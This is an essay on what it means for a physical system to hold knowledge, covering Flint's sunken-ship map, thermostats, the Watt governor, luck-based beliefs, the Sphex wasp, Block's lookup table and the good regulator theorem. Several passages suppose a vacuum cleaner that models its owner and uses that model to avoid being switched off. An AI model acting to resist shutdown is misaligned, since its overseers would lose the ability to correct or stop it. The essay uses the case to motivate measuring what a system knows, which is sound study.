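Flint doesn't think his relocation test succeeds as a definition. His counterexample is a ship that sinks with an accurate map of a coastline before anyone has steered by it. Scrambling the map wouldn't have changed the ship's course, and if the ship had been moved to another coast, the mismatch with the map wouldn't have affected its course either. Under a strict action-guidance definition, the map was never knowledge, even though anyone aboard could have seen an accurate map taking shape.

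One reader wasn't troubled by this, since the crew were acquiring information and then lost it. Flint supposes that the ship is heading into a storm that will certainly destroy it, which rules out the reply that the ship might have survived and used the map. He also has a practical reason to care, since a vacuum cleaner that modeled human psychology would concern him whether or not it acted on the model.

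The obvious fix is to count what someone could do with a state. In a comment on Flint's post, Charlie Steiner suggests that we call the map knowledge because we expect people who might come across maps to be able to read them. Another commenter, johnswentworth, offers a way to make this exact, by treating information as removing a constraint on action. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way until someone hands him a paper with a different symbol for each kind.

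So we can compare the best policy that may depend on a state *r* with the best policy that may not:

max E[S(π(*o*, *r*), *w*)] − max E[S(π(*o*), *w*)],

where E is the average over situations and each maximum is over all policies of that kind. For the delivery robot at a junction where both sides are equally likely, the best policy without M or the log succeeds half the time. Reading M raises this to 0.9, and reading the log raises it to 1. M is therefore worth 0.4 and the log 0.5, although the robot gets 0.4 from M and nothing from the log. The same calculation makes the sunken map valuable, since a navigator who had it could have avoided the rocks.

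But if we allow any policy, far too much counts as knowledge again. Some policy could decode the marks that light has left on an orbiting rock, even if nobody could ever find or carry out that policy. So we need to specify who the user is.

*Could we try like an ‘agent relative’ definition of knowledge accumulation?*, a reader's reply to Flint, does this. A region such as a sheet of parchment holds knowledge of the coastline for a navigator to the extent that she can adapt her behavior to the coastline by looking at the parchment and not at the coast. The reply gives four signs that she is already using it:

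- Changing the map changes how she steers.
- Without the map, she would reach her destination from fewer starting conditions.
- With the map, also seeing the coast would help her only a little.
- Without the map, seeing the coast would help her a lot.

The last two check that the map helps because of what it shows about the coast. M behaves in the same way. If the robot could see the recipient directly, its success would rise to 1, from 0.9 with M and from 0.5 without it.

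An unused map can then count as knowledge if a small change, such as carrying it onto the navigator's ship, would put it to use. This doesn't work, as acknowledged in the reply, for a navigator on the other side of the world, who has no reason to consult the map unless we also change her goal. That seems fixable, because an investigator can specify both the user and her goal, and ask what she could do with the map if she wanted to reach that coast. Deciding how small the change has to be is harder. With enough rebuilding, almost any machine could use almost any record, but the rebuilding may then have supplied most of the knowledge.

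A better limit is the amount of computation the user needs. A reader objected that Flint treats the map and the go-kart's hard drive differently without good reason, since someone could retrieve the hard drive as easily as board the ship. The reader suggested that they differ because a map shows the route almost at once, while someone with the drive's sensor data would first have to work out the shape of the track.

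In a comment on Flint's first post, Chloe Thompson proposed measuring knowledge by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The more a record shortens the program needed to produce a fact, the more knowledge of that fact it would hold. She soon noticed that this measure leaves out how long the program takes to run. Suppose a computer stores only cryptographic hashes, which are scrambled summaries of data designed to be practically impossible to reverse. A short program can try every possible input until one gives the right hash, but it might run for longer than the age of the universe. The hashes hold a lot of knowledge by this measure, even though nobody can act on them.

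Running time is therefore the better measure, and it gives a curve instead of a yes or no. Given a user and a goal, we can ask how much a state improves the user's success after a minute of computation, an hour or a year. A map helps a navigator within a minute. Ten thousand hours of video from passing ships might help her after months of work, and the orbiting rock will never help her in practice.

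This answers Flint's question about his vacuum cleaner, though it still isn't the agent-free definition he wanted. The owner can treat the vacuum cleaner, with its own processor, as the user and ask what it could do within an hour to avoid being switched off. A finished model of human psychology might help it a lot, while stored videos would probably help very little. But if the vacuum cleaner can send the videos to a much faster computer, the owner should count that computer as part of the user, and the videos may then be nearly as worrying as the model.

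## Judging thermostats and other simple controllers

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals, such as brass and steel, joined along their length. Brass expands more than steel when heated, so the strip bends one way as the room warms and the other way as it cools. When the strip bends far enough as the room cools, a contact at its end closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. A small magnet holds the contact closed until the strip pulls away from it, so the furnace turns off at a higher temperature than it turns on. A thermostat set to 20 °C might turn the furnace on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C.

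In the general form, K is the bend of the strip, and F is the fact that the room is too cold, too hot or in between. The contact is the consumer, and the goal G is a room between 18 and 22 °C. The bend matches the temperature, and the contact uses it to control the furnace. We can check that success depends on the match by holding a candle under the thermostat on a cold day. The strip bends as it would in a hot room, the furnace stays off, and the room gets too cold. So the bend of the strip is knowledge of the room's temperature relative to this goal.

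Many people are sure that a thermostat doesn't know anything, so they would reject any definition of knowledge that implies it does.

### Minimal beliefs, or none

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argues for ascribing three beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. In McCarthy's view, the thermostat has no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. It also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", which belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

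McCarthy admits that we can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But he thinks it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone predict or repair the machine. The same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature with metal strips, gas-filled bellows or digital sensors. He prefers to ascribe as few beliefs as will account for a system's behavior, so he ascribes none to stones.

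McCarthy's reasons and the general form sometimes lead to different verdicts. Suppose someone cuts the wires to the furnace. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it that way could help someone fix it. Under the general form, the bend is no longer knowledge, because the room gets cold whether or not the bend is correct. We can treat the strip like Flint's map on the sinking ship, by asking what it would contribute if someone reconnected the wires.

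Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, also grants the thermostat beliefs, but very thin ones. With different sensors and outputs, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about the mechanism itself makes its states about heat. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, so its states are more definitely about heat and about the room it heats. Dennett sees no "magic moment" in this progression when the device starts to represent the world.

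Defining knowledge this way could make almost anything a believer. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture hall, which could be described as believing it is at the center of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. He rules it out because this description predicts nothing we didn't already know. An engineer could say that describing a thermostat as a believer adds nothing either, and Robert Nozick suggested that brilliant Martians could say the same of describing us that way, because they could predict our movements from physics alone. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss real patterns. People can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and words, and the effect on the market is about the same. Thermostats with different mechanisms also form such a pattern, though a much smaller one.

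Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thinks people are only speaking metaphorically when they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open or that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature. They talk this way because tools are extensions of our own purposes. Searle's main argument is about computers. He imagines sitting in a locked room and following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that a computer has no understanding at all, not even a partial one like his understanding of German.

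Searle is probably right that a thermostat understands nothing, but the action-guidance definition doesn't require understanding. His remark about purposes is harder to answer, because the goal of a warm room does come from the people who make and use the thermostat. The general form of the definition allows this, since it always treats knowledge as relative to a goal. Anyone who requires knowledge to serve the system's *own* goals has to explain what would make a goal its own.

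Dretske's requirement that a state acquire its role through learning offers one explanation of why a thermostat doesn't qualify as knowing the temperature. The strip controls the furnace because it indicates the temperature, but it has that role because an engineer knew this and connected it to the circuit, not because the thermostat learned anything. Unlike Searle's objection, Dretske's requirement specifies what a thermostat would need in order to qualify.

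### The Watt governor

A steam engine's speed tends to change with its load and steam pressure. James Watt's governor keeps the speed steady with a vertical spindle driven by the engine's flywheel. Two hinged arms with heavy balls on the ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward, and a linkage partly closes the valve that lets in steam. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

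Let θ be the angle between each arm and the spindle, Ω the spindle's rate of rotation in radians per second, *l* the length of the arms, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *r* a friction constant. Ignoring the weight of the linkage, the arms move according to

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt.

The first term describes the rotation throwing the arms outward, the second gravity pulling them down, and the third friction slowing them. Once the arms have settled at a fixed angle, with the spindle turning at a constant speed, the equation reduces to cos θ = *g*/(*l*Ω²). Arms half a meter long then hang at about 44° at 50 turns a minute and about 60° at 60 turns a minute. Someone with this formula could calculate the spindle's speed from the angle of the arms.

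The philosopher Tim van Gelder nevertheless argued in 1995 that nothing in the governor represents speed. Equations can describe how it works without using the idea of representation, so calling the arms' angle a representation adds nothing. The angle also corresponds to the speed only when the speed is steady, because the arms take a moment to rise when the engine speeds up. The arms and the engine constantly influence each other, a relationship van Gelder thought too subtle to describe as one representing the other. He suggested that the mind might work more like a governor than a digital computer.

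Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, recounts the dispute that followed. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the speed of the flywheel. The speed can't move a valve directly, so the engine needs something that varies with speed and can move the valve. In Millikan's terms, the spindle and arms are the producer and the valve is the consumer.

Bechtel's view fits the general form better. If we clamp the arms at 44°, the valve stays where it is, and the engine races when its load falls. The time lag also supports his view, because while the arms lag behind, the valve is in the wrong position for the current speed, and a badly adjusted governor can make an engine swing repeatedly between too fast and too slow. So the governor works worse when the angle doesn't match the speed, as the dependence condition requires. Mutual influence doesn't count against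 his view, because a thermostat and a room also influence each other, and we can still interfere with the strip alone. The equations don't count against it either, because we could also predict every turn of the delivery robot from its circuit diagram without mentioning what M represents.

Tonneau thinks van Gelder and Bechtel probably disagreed because they had different conceptions of representation. He is reviewing a book by the philosopher of science William Ramsey (not Frank Ramsey), who wants a stricter conception. Ramsey objects to calling something a representation merely because it reliably responds to something else, even if that is its function. A gun's firing pin is designed to move when someone pulls the trigger, but it doesn't represent anything. For Ramsey, the best examples of internal representation are models that share the structure of what they represent and that a system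 uses as a substitute for it when solving a problem, as a rat might use an internal map of a maze.

The firing pin is also a problem for the general form of the definition. Suppose the goal is for the gun to fire when, and only when, someone pulls the trigger. The pin's forward position matches the fact that someone has pulled the trigger, the cartridge responds to the pin, and if the pin moved at the wrong time, the gun would fire by accident. So the pin's position seems to be knowledge relative to this goal. Anyone who can't accept this needs to add a condition to the definition.

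### Where to draw the line

It is easier to judge the possible conditions by applying them to more than one device. Consider the following three alongside the bimetal thermostat.

- A learning thermostat records when people turn the dial. If they turn up the heat at 6:30 on several mornings, it begins to do so itself.
- A Braitenberg vehicle is one of a series of simple machines imagined by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. It has a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, faster in brighter light. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle turns left toward the lamp.
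- A robot vacuum makes a floor plan of the home as it moves around. It uses the plan to find places it hasn't cleaned, to get back to its charger and to go to the kitchen when someone asks it to.

All of these controllers satisfy the general form. In the Braitenberg vehicle, K is the difference between the two sensor readings, and if someone scrambled it, the vehicle would seldom reach the lamp. Virgo and colleagues list Braitenberg's work among agents that seem to manage without an internal model. They argue that an observer can still attribute beliefs to any successful regulator, but that these beliefs may be trivial.

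**Memory.** One possible condition is that the system can hold a state after its cause is gone. The strip can't, because it bends back as the room warms, but the switch can. At 20 °C, the furnace is on if the room was last at 19 °C and off if it was last at 21 °C, so the switch stores one bit about the past and uses it. Requiring the state to last longer would exclude the switch, but any minimum duration would be arbitrary. A better condition is that the system uses a stored state to deal with something it can't currently sense, as the vacuum does when it heads for a charger two rooms away and the learning thermostat does when it warms the house for people who are still asleep.

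Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition": we may explain behavior by beliefs and goals only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can describe all of this behavior as a response to one trigger. But suppose an animal has run, swum and climbed to get food, in response to many different smells and sounds. In each case it did something that would get it food, so we can predict that it will dig if the food is underground.

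The thermostat fails this condition because one trigger explains everything it does. Adding a second action wouldn't help, since a strip that also turned on an air conditioner would just have two triggers. The learning thermostat's schedule also has only one use, setting the target temperature. The vacuum uses one map for several goals, and someone who knows what is on the map can predict what the vacuum will do when given a new destination.

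Having several uses also gives us a better basis for saying that a system is wrong. When we hold a candle under the thermostat, we could say the strip is wrong about the room or right about its own temperature. The thermostat behaves the same either way, and we call it an error because we care about the room. Bennett discusses an animal that catches flies but sometimes snaps at bits of bark in the wind. If it also catches flies in other ways, and ignores bark the rest of the time, we have evidence that it wants flies and mistook the bark for one. The thermostat has no other behavior that could provide such evidence.

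**Correcting errors.** Every regulator corrects errors in the quantity it regulates, so a useful condition has to be about errors in the system's own internal states. If a thermostat's strip warps and reads two degrees too high, the room stays two degrees too cold until someone fixes it. The learning thermostat can correct its schedule when people override it, but it can't correct its sensor. The vacuum can revise its map when it bumps into a sofa that someone has moved.

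McCarthy wanted a heating system for his own house that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed it was cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water and failed because a valve was stuck. His heating system had no way of knowing this.

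**Learning.** A system can learn facts without learning what to do with them. The vacuum learns where the walls are, but programmers decided in advance how a wall on the map affects its wheels. By Dretske's standard, these map entries get their job from a designer, just as the strip does. The learning thermostat does better by this standard, because its 6:30 clock reading began turning up the heat as a result of what people did at that time. But it is hard to believe this makes the thermostat a better candidate for knowledge than the vacuum.

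Bennett gives learning a more modest role. If an animal has many ways of getting food, we can expect it to find another one only if this variety isn't a coincidence. Either learning or evolution can explain the variety, and Bennett accepts either.

| Condition | Bimetal thermostat | Learning thermostat | Braitenberg vehicle | Vacuum with a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the general form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
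| Holds a state when its cause is absent | Only in the switch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses a stored state to deal with what it can't sense | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses one state for several goals | No | No | No | Yes |
| Corrects its own internal states | No | Schedule only | No | Yes |
| Learns facts | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learns what a state should make it do | No | Yes | No | No |

A condition is principled if we would have reason to care about it even if nobody had brought up thermostats. Dealing with absent things, using one state for several goals and correcting internal states all meet this standard, because each helps us predict how a system will cope with untested situations. Learning facts does too, to a lesser extent, since a system that learns can adapt to a new home. Dretske's condition serves in his theory to explain why a state causes movement. As a threshold for knowledge,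 though, it excludes the thermostat because of the device's origins, and we learn little from it about what a device can do. Requiring a minimum storage time, or ruling out anything designed, would mainly serve to exclude the thermostat.

None of the principled conditions shows that the general form is wrong about the thermostat. The bend matches the temperature, and the room stays warm because of it. But this knowledge has a single use, so we can't predict much from it. Bennett points out that even if a property comes in degrees, some things can have none of it. So Dennett can be right that there is no magic moment even if the thermostat has no beliefs.

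The condition about several goals matters most to the owner of Flint's vacuum cleaner. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a state that tracks his mood. If that state only makes the motor run more quietly when he is irritable, he probably has little to worry about. But if it also affects when the vacuum cleaner requests repairs and how it behaves when he reaches for the off switch, he should expect it to influence other behavior that he hasn't seen yet.

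## Telling knowledge from luck and from hardwired success

The strip in a working thermostat accurately indicates the room's temperature because that temperature bends it. A state can also be accurate by accident, and it then guides action just as well.

In Plato's *Meno* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares two people who lead travelers to the town of Larissa. One knows the way. The other has never been there but has a true opinion about which way it is, and both arrive. Meno objects that someone with knowledge always finds the right way, while someone with a true opinion finds it only sometimes. Socrates answers that the second person is also always right, for as long as he holds the true opinion. But true opinions run away, he says, like the legendary moving statues of the sculptor Daedalus, until someone ties them down by working out the causes. They then become knowledge,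 which lasts.

Bertrand Russell gave a modern example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells. Someone looks at a clock at noon and it reads noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Suppose she catches the 12:05 train because of what she read. Her belief matches the time, she acts on it, and she would have missed the train if the clock had stopped at one. On this occasion, her belief satisfies every part of the general form. The fault appears only when we average over other occasions, since somebody who relied on that clock every day would miss most of her trains. But then we have to decide which occasions to include, because the clock is never wrong if she only looks at it at noon.

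### Conditions against luck

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a belief is knowledge only if the person would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false. A belief based on a clock stopped at noon fails this sensitivity condition, because at one o'clock the person would still have believed it was noon. Nozick also required that the person would keep the belief if circumstances were slightly different but the belief were still true, which philosophers call adherence.

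Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa defended a different condition called safety, on which a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong. The woman's belief about the time fails this condition too, because she could easily have looked at the clock a few minutes earlier and been wrong. Sosa later required that a belief be true because of the believer's competence. Her belief also fails this requirement, because her skill at reading clocks isn't why it is true.

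Philosophers usually state these conditions in terms of possible worlds that resemble ours. An investigator studying a machine can create some of those situations. Suppose the delivery robot's memory bit M reads "left" on a trip where the recipient is on the left.

| Condition | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Put the recipient on the right before the sensor sets M | M reads "right" |
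| Adherence | Keep her on the left, but alter the lighting or the robot's angle a little | M still reads "left" |
| Safety | Rerun the trip in the ways it could easily have gone, with her on either side | M is correct on all or nearly all of the reruns |
| Success through competence | Block the sensor and rerun the trip | M is correct only by chance |

If a power surge set M to "left", blocking the sensor would make no difference, so M fails the last check even though it is correct.

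A sensor that is right 90% of the time passes these checks only some of the time, and safety is stricter than the 90% suggests. Williamson allows no errors in any close case, while Pritchard tolerates a few, but not in the very closest cases. If the sensor's errors are random, M could easily have been wrong on any given trip, so neither philosopher would count it as knowledge even when it is right. But if the errors happen only when the lens fogs up, on one trip in ten, M is safe on the other nine. The sensor is right 90% of the time in both cases, so anyone applying safety to a machine has to find out what causes its errors as well as how often they happen.

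Safety can also be too lenient. Suppose M is stuck at "left" in a building where the right-hand corridor has no rooms. M is safe because it could not easily have been wrong, but it would still read "left" if someone built a room on the right and the recipient moved there. Philosophers have a reason to want this leniency. Under Nozick's sensitivity condition, I can know that I have hands but not that I am not a handless brain in a vat, because a deceived brain would also believe that it wasn't one. Nozick therefore had to accept that people can know one thing, see that a second thing follows from it, and still not know the second. Safety avoids this problem by ignoring remote possibilities. But sensitivity is more useful to an investigator who wants to know whether a state tracks anything, because it detects when a bit is stuck.

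A belief can be both sensitive and safe and still be true by luck. *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* (2015) describes a clock designed to run backward between four and five o'clock. Its owner wakes from a nap at exactly 4:30, sees the hands at 4:30, and believes that is the time. Her belief is sensitive because she wouldn't have held it if it weren't 4:30. A minute later, for example, the hands would have pointed to 4:29. Her belief is also safe because the hands point to 4:30 only when it is 4:30, so it couldn't easily have been false. Yet she is right by luck, because she happened to look at the only moment in that hour when the clock is correct.

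Pritchard handles cases like this by asking whether she could easily have formed some other false belief on the same basis. She could have if her basis is looking at the clock, but not if it is seeing the hands at 4:30. The paper argues that it must be the latter, since merely looking at a clock is no reason to believe that it is any particular time. Requiring her success to come from her own abilities doesn't help much, because she reads the clock well.

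The problem is easier for someone examining a device. Because the clock itself is being tested, the investigator should check whether all its readings are correct, not only whether they change when the time does. The backward clock is correct at only one of the sixty whole minutes from 4:00 to 4:59.

### A robot that always turns left

If we remove the robot's sensor and memory bit and wire its steering to turn left on every trip, it will deliver every parcel in a building where the recipient is always on the left. The original robot, with its imperfect sensor, fails on one trip in ten. If we judged knowledge by success alone, the robot with no information about the recipient would seem to know more.

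The hardwired robot has no memory state to scramble, but we could treat its wiring as K, since someone could have wired it the other way. If we rewire the robot to turn right, its success rate falls from 1 to 0, so the dependence inequality holds. But if we scramble the wiring only across this robot's own trips, every draw is "left" and its success rate stays at 1.

Suppose instead that recipients are always on the left in half of the buildings and always on the right in the other half. A factory finds out which kind of building each customer has and wires the robot to match, so every robot succeeds. If we shuffle the wiring among the robots at random, half of them no longer match their buildings, and the success rate falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Across the fleet, the wiring carries one bit of information about the building, and success depends on that information.

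The size of the fall depends on the mix of buildings. If a share *p* of them have recipients on the left, randomly exchanged wiring matches with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so success falls by

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

That is 0.5 when the two kinds are equally common, 0.18 when 90% of buildings are of the left-hand kind, about 0.02 at 99%, and 0 when all of them are. The robot in any one left-hand building is physically the same throughout, so the verdict depends on the population of cases compared, which an investigator has to choose to suit the question. Comparing buildings shows whether the factory fits its robots to their buildings. Comparing trips on which the recipient has moved shows whether a robot would cope if she moved, and this robot fails half of those trips if she is equally often on either side.

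Before delivery, the factory has the knowledge. The order form records the kind of building, and if someone shuffled the forms, the factory would ship mismatched robots. After delivery, the state that success depends on is in the robot, since changing its wiring would lose every parcel, while destroying the form would have no effect. The same wiring would be an error in another kind of building, but that is no reason to locate the knowledge in the match between robot and building. M needs a match too, and nobody concludes that M's knowledge is partly in the corridor. The factory keeps only the ability to respond when a customer remodels.

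A factory could also produce a well-matched fleet without finding out what kind of building each customer has, by wiring its robots at random and letting customers throw away the ones that fail. The remaining robots would all match, and exchanging their wiring would again cut success to 0.5. Natural selection works in much this way.

Pure luck is different, but a single robot can't reveal the difference. If a factory wires robots at random and nobody checks them, half will match, and no test can tell a matching robot from one wired to order. Testing the next twenty robots would probably show whether the factory wires at random, since twenty random wirings all match only about once in a million times. That test is impossible for a one-off like Swampman, the philosopher's accidental double, because there are no further cases to check.

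### The digger wasp

The best-known example of inborn success is a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which paralyzes a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he made one wasp repeat this forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behavior that seems thoughtful but is mechanical.

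Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, shows that the evidence was mixed from the start. Fabre himself found another colony whose wasps began pulling the cricket straight in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham, who repeated the test on an American *Sphex*, found that it gave up the routine after four to seven repetitions. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who left out the Peckhams' result even though his apparent source reported it in the same paragraph. In the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five stopped looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

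The repeated visit may also be more useful than it looks. Some digger wasps use it to turn around so that they can pull the prey in behind them. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey was almost certainly useful because prey can get stuck in the burrow.

Unlike the robot that always turns left, even Fabre's most stubborn wasp found the cricket in its new place each time and fetched it. But she didn't use the fact that she had already looked inside the nest. Other digger wasps clearly do use what they find in their nests. In a 1930s study, Gerard Baerends and his wife gave wasps plaster nests so that the couple could change the number of caterpillars inside. After inspecting a nest, a wasp adjusted how much food she brought to it according to how many caterpillars were left and how much the larva had grown. A single inspection could affect her behavior into the following day. By the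 standards that separate a mapping vacuum from a thermostat, this memory is a much better candidate for knowledge than the routine around it. So asking which facts a wasp knows is more useful than asking whether wasps are mindless.

The routine itself seems to be inborn. A *Sphex* closes her burrow and leaves before her eggs hatch, so her daughters can't learn it by watching her. But it fits what they will need to do, and we could describe that fit as we did with the fleet. *Sphex* wasps hunt crickets and grasshoppers, *Ammophila* mostly caterpillars, and bee-wolves honeybees. If we swapped these hunting routines among the species at random, many of the wasps would probably fail to feed their young. So the inborn routine carries information about how to provide for a species' larvae when we compare species, but not when we compare the days of one wasp's life, because it doesn't vary from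 day to day.

### Block's lookup table

Stored responses can produce far more varied behavior than a wasp's. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. The number of these conversations is huge but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. After each new sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster, because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

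Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He thinks the machine is unintelligent because all it does is look things up, and that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it.

Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence still fails if an unintelligent machine could satisfy it in principle. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against him that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processing.

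Block's argument is about intelligence, and whether the machine has knowledge is a less simple question. The machine keeps a record of the conversation so far and uses it to pick the next line. If someone tells it that her name is Ann and later asks what her name is, it answers correctly. Scrambling the record would make it fail, so under the general form of the definition, the machine knows what she told it.

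It is harder to say whether the machine knows that Paris is the capital of France. Countless stored conversations state this fact or take it for granted, but the programmers wrote each reply separately. If we change one entry to say "Lyon", the machine will still recommend a trip to Paris to see the French parliament. In a system that stores the fact once and consults it for many purposes, one change would alter all of these replies. An investigator can therefore tell the two systems apart, even when they behave identically, by changing one internal state and seeing how many different actions change with it.

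### Is built-in fit knowledge?

The best reason to count built-in fit as knowledge is that it may be indistinguishable from learned fit. Suppose a robot learns in its first week that the recipient is always on the left, and sets a switch to "left". Its owner then removes its sensor. A second robot comes from the factory without a sensor and with the same switch already set to "left", because someone there checked the building. The two robots are now identical, so they will act the same way in every situation. Many people would say that the first robot remembers where the recipient is. If it does, it is hard to deny that the second knows this too, since its switch is also right for a reason.

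On its own, the fleet comparison would count too many things as knowledge. A locksmith cuts keys to fit their locks, and if we exchanged the keys in a town at random, hardly anyone could get into their house. But it would be silly to say that a key knows its lock. The general form can exclude the key, because no consumer uses the key's shape to select among actions. It can't so easily exclude a switch that permanently sets a robot's steering. Hetherington mentions digestion as reliably directed but never learnt. A stomach suits the food its owner eats, but few people would call that knowledge of the food.

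Built-in fit also lacks the stability that Socrates valued. The switch stays in the robot, but nothing ties it to the recipient, so the robot will keep turning left after she moves. Similarly, the agents in CoinRun kept running to the right after the coin had moved. Socrates gets Meno to agree that people have neither knowledge nor true opinion by nature. But he also says that tying an opinion down is a kind of recollection, which suggests that some of what people come to know was in them all along.

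The two sides are mostly arguing about different facts. The factory robot's switch can reasonably be called knowledge of what kind of building the robot is in, because the factory would have set it differently for another building. But it isn't knowledge of where the recipient is today, because nothing about today could have changed it. Likewise, the switch in the robot that learned for a week and then lost its sensor is a memory of that week, and it stops being a good guide to the present as soon as the recipient can move.

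## The good regulator theorem and what good control proves

To find out whether a robot's success came from knowledge, luck or wiring, we had to block its sensor, move the recipient or learn how the factory made it. If every system needed a model of its surroundings to control them well, a record of good performance would be enough on its own to answer that question.

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved the statement in the title. A regulator acts to keep outcomes good despite disturbances. Their examples include an airport's control tower in the snow and the brain of a hunter shooting at a pheasant that could fly past at any angle. Engineers already built models to help them design regulators, but they thought of this as optional. Conant and Ashby concluded that it was compulsory, and that a brain, so far as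 it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

### The proof

The theorem involves three variables. S is the state of the regulated system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which depends only on S and R. Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is defined by how likely it is to give each response in each state. It is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

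Suppose a controller sets an office's heating and cooling once a day. The air conditioner runs only when the office is above 20 °C. The table shows the office's temperature for each combination of weather and setting.

| Weather | Share of days | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 50% | 20 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild | 25% | 30 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Hot | 25% | 40 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

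If the controller always chooses "off", the office is at 10 °C on half of the days, 20 °C on a quarter and 30 °C on a quarter, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. If the controller heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days, the office is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero.

The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state, and the two responses lead to different outcomes.
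2. Make it give one of them more often, choosing the one whose outcome is already more common overall. (If the two outcomes are equally common, either will do.) The probabilities of the two outcomes become more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. But then the regulator wasn't optimal after all.
3. So in any given state, all the responses that an optimal regulator ever gives must lead to the same outcome. This is the lemma at the heart of the proof.
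4. Now pick one of those responses for each state and have the regulator always give it. The outcomes stay the same, so the regulator is still optimal. It is also simpler, because its response is now a function of the system's state.

For example, if a controller heats the office on only half of the cold days, the office is at 20 °C on 75% of all days and at 10 °C on the rest, so the temperature has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Heating on three quarters of the cold days lowers the entropy to 0.54 bits, and heating on all of them lowers it to zero. But on mild days the controller could choose randomly between "off" and "cool" without affecting the temperature. Conant and Ashby accept that such a regulator can be optimal without being a model, but they consider it unnecessarily complex.

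Conant and Ashby prove that the responses of the simplest optimal regulator are a function of the system's states. They call this regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

### The gap between the title and the result

Wentworth (2021) writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a math paper. Modeling a system usually means reconstructing its variables or structure from limited information, and the theorem doesn't show that a regulator has to do this.

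One problem is that the proof lets the regulator respond to S directly, so it assumes that the regulator always has perfect information about the system. The office controller, for example, is given the correct weather, so using the theorem to prove that the controller knows the weather would be circular.

Another problem is that almost anything counts as a model. A regulator that just copies S counts, as Wentworth points out, and so does one that always gives the same response. Suppose the office buys a unit with an "auto" setting that produces 20 °C in any weather. A controller stuck on "auto" is optimal and as simple as possible, and its response is a constant function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather. In the same way, the robot that always turns left counts as a model of a building where everyone is on the left.

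Conant and Ashby's summary goes further and calls the regulator "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means the two match exactly. But even without an "auto" setting, the office controller could choose "cool" on both mild and hot days, so its responses would not distinguish the two. Conant and Ashby admit that "isomorphism" has so many definitions that one could seemingly make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definition.

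Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. A delivery robot that misses the recipient on every trip has an outcome with zero entropy, just like one that always finds her.

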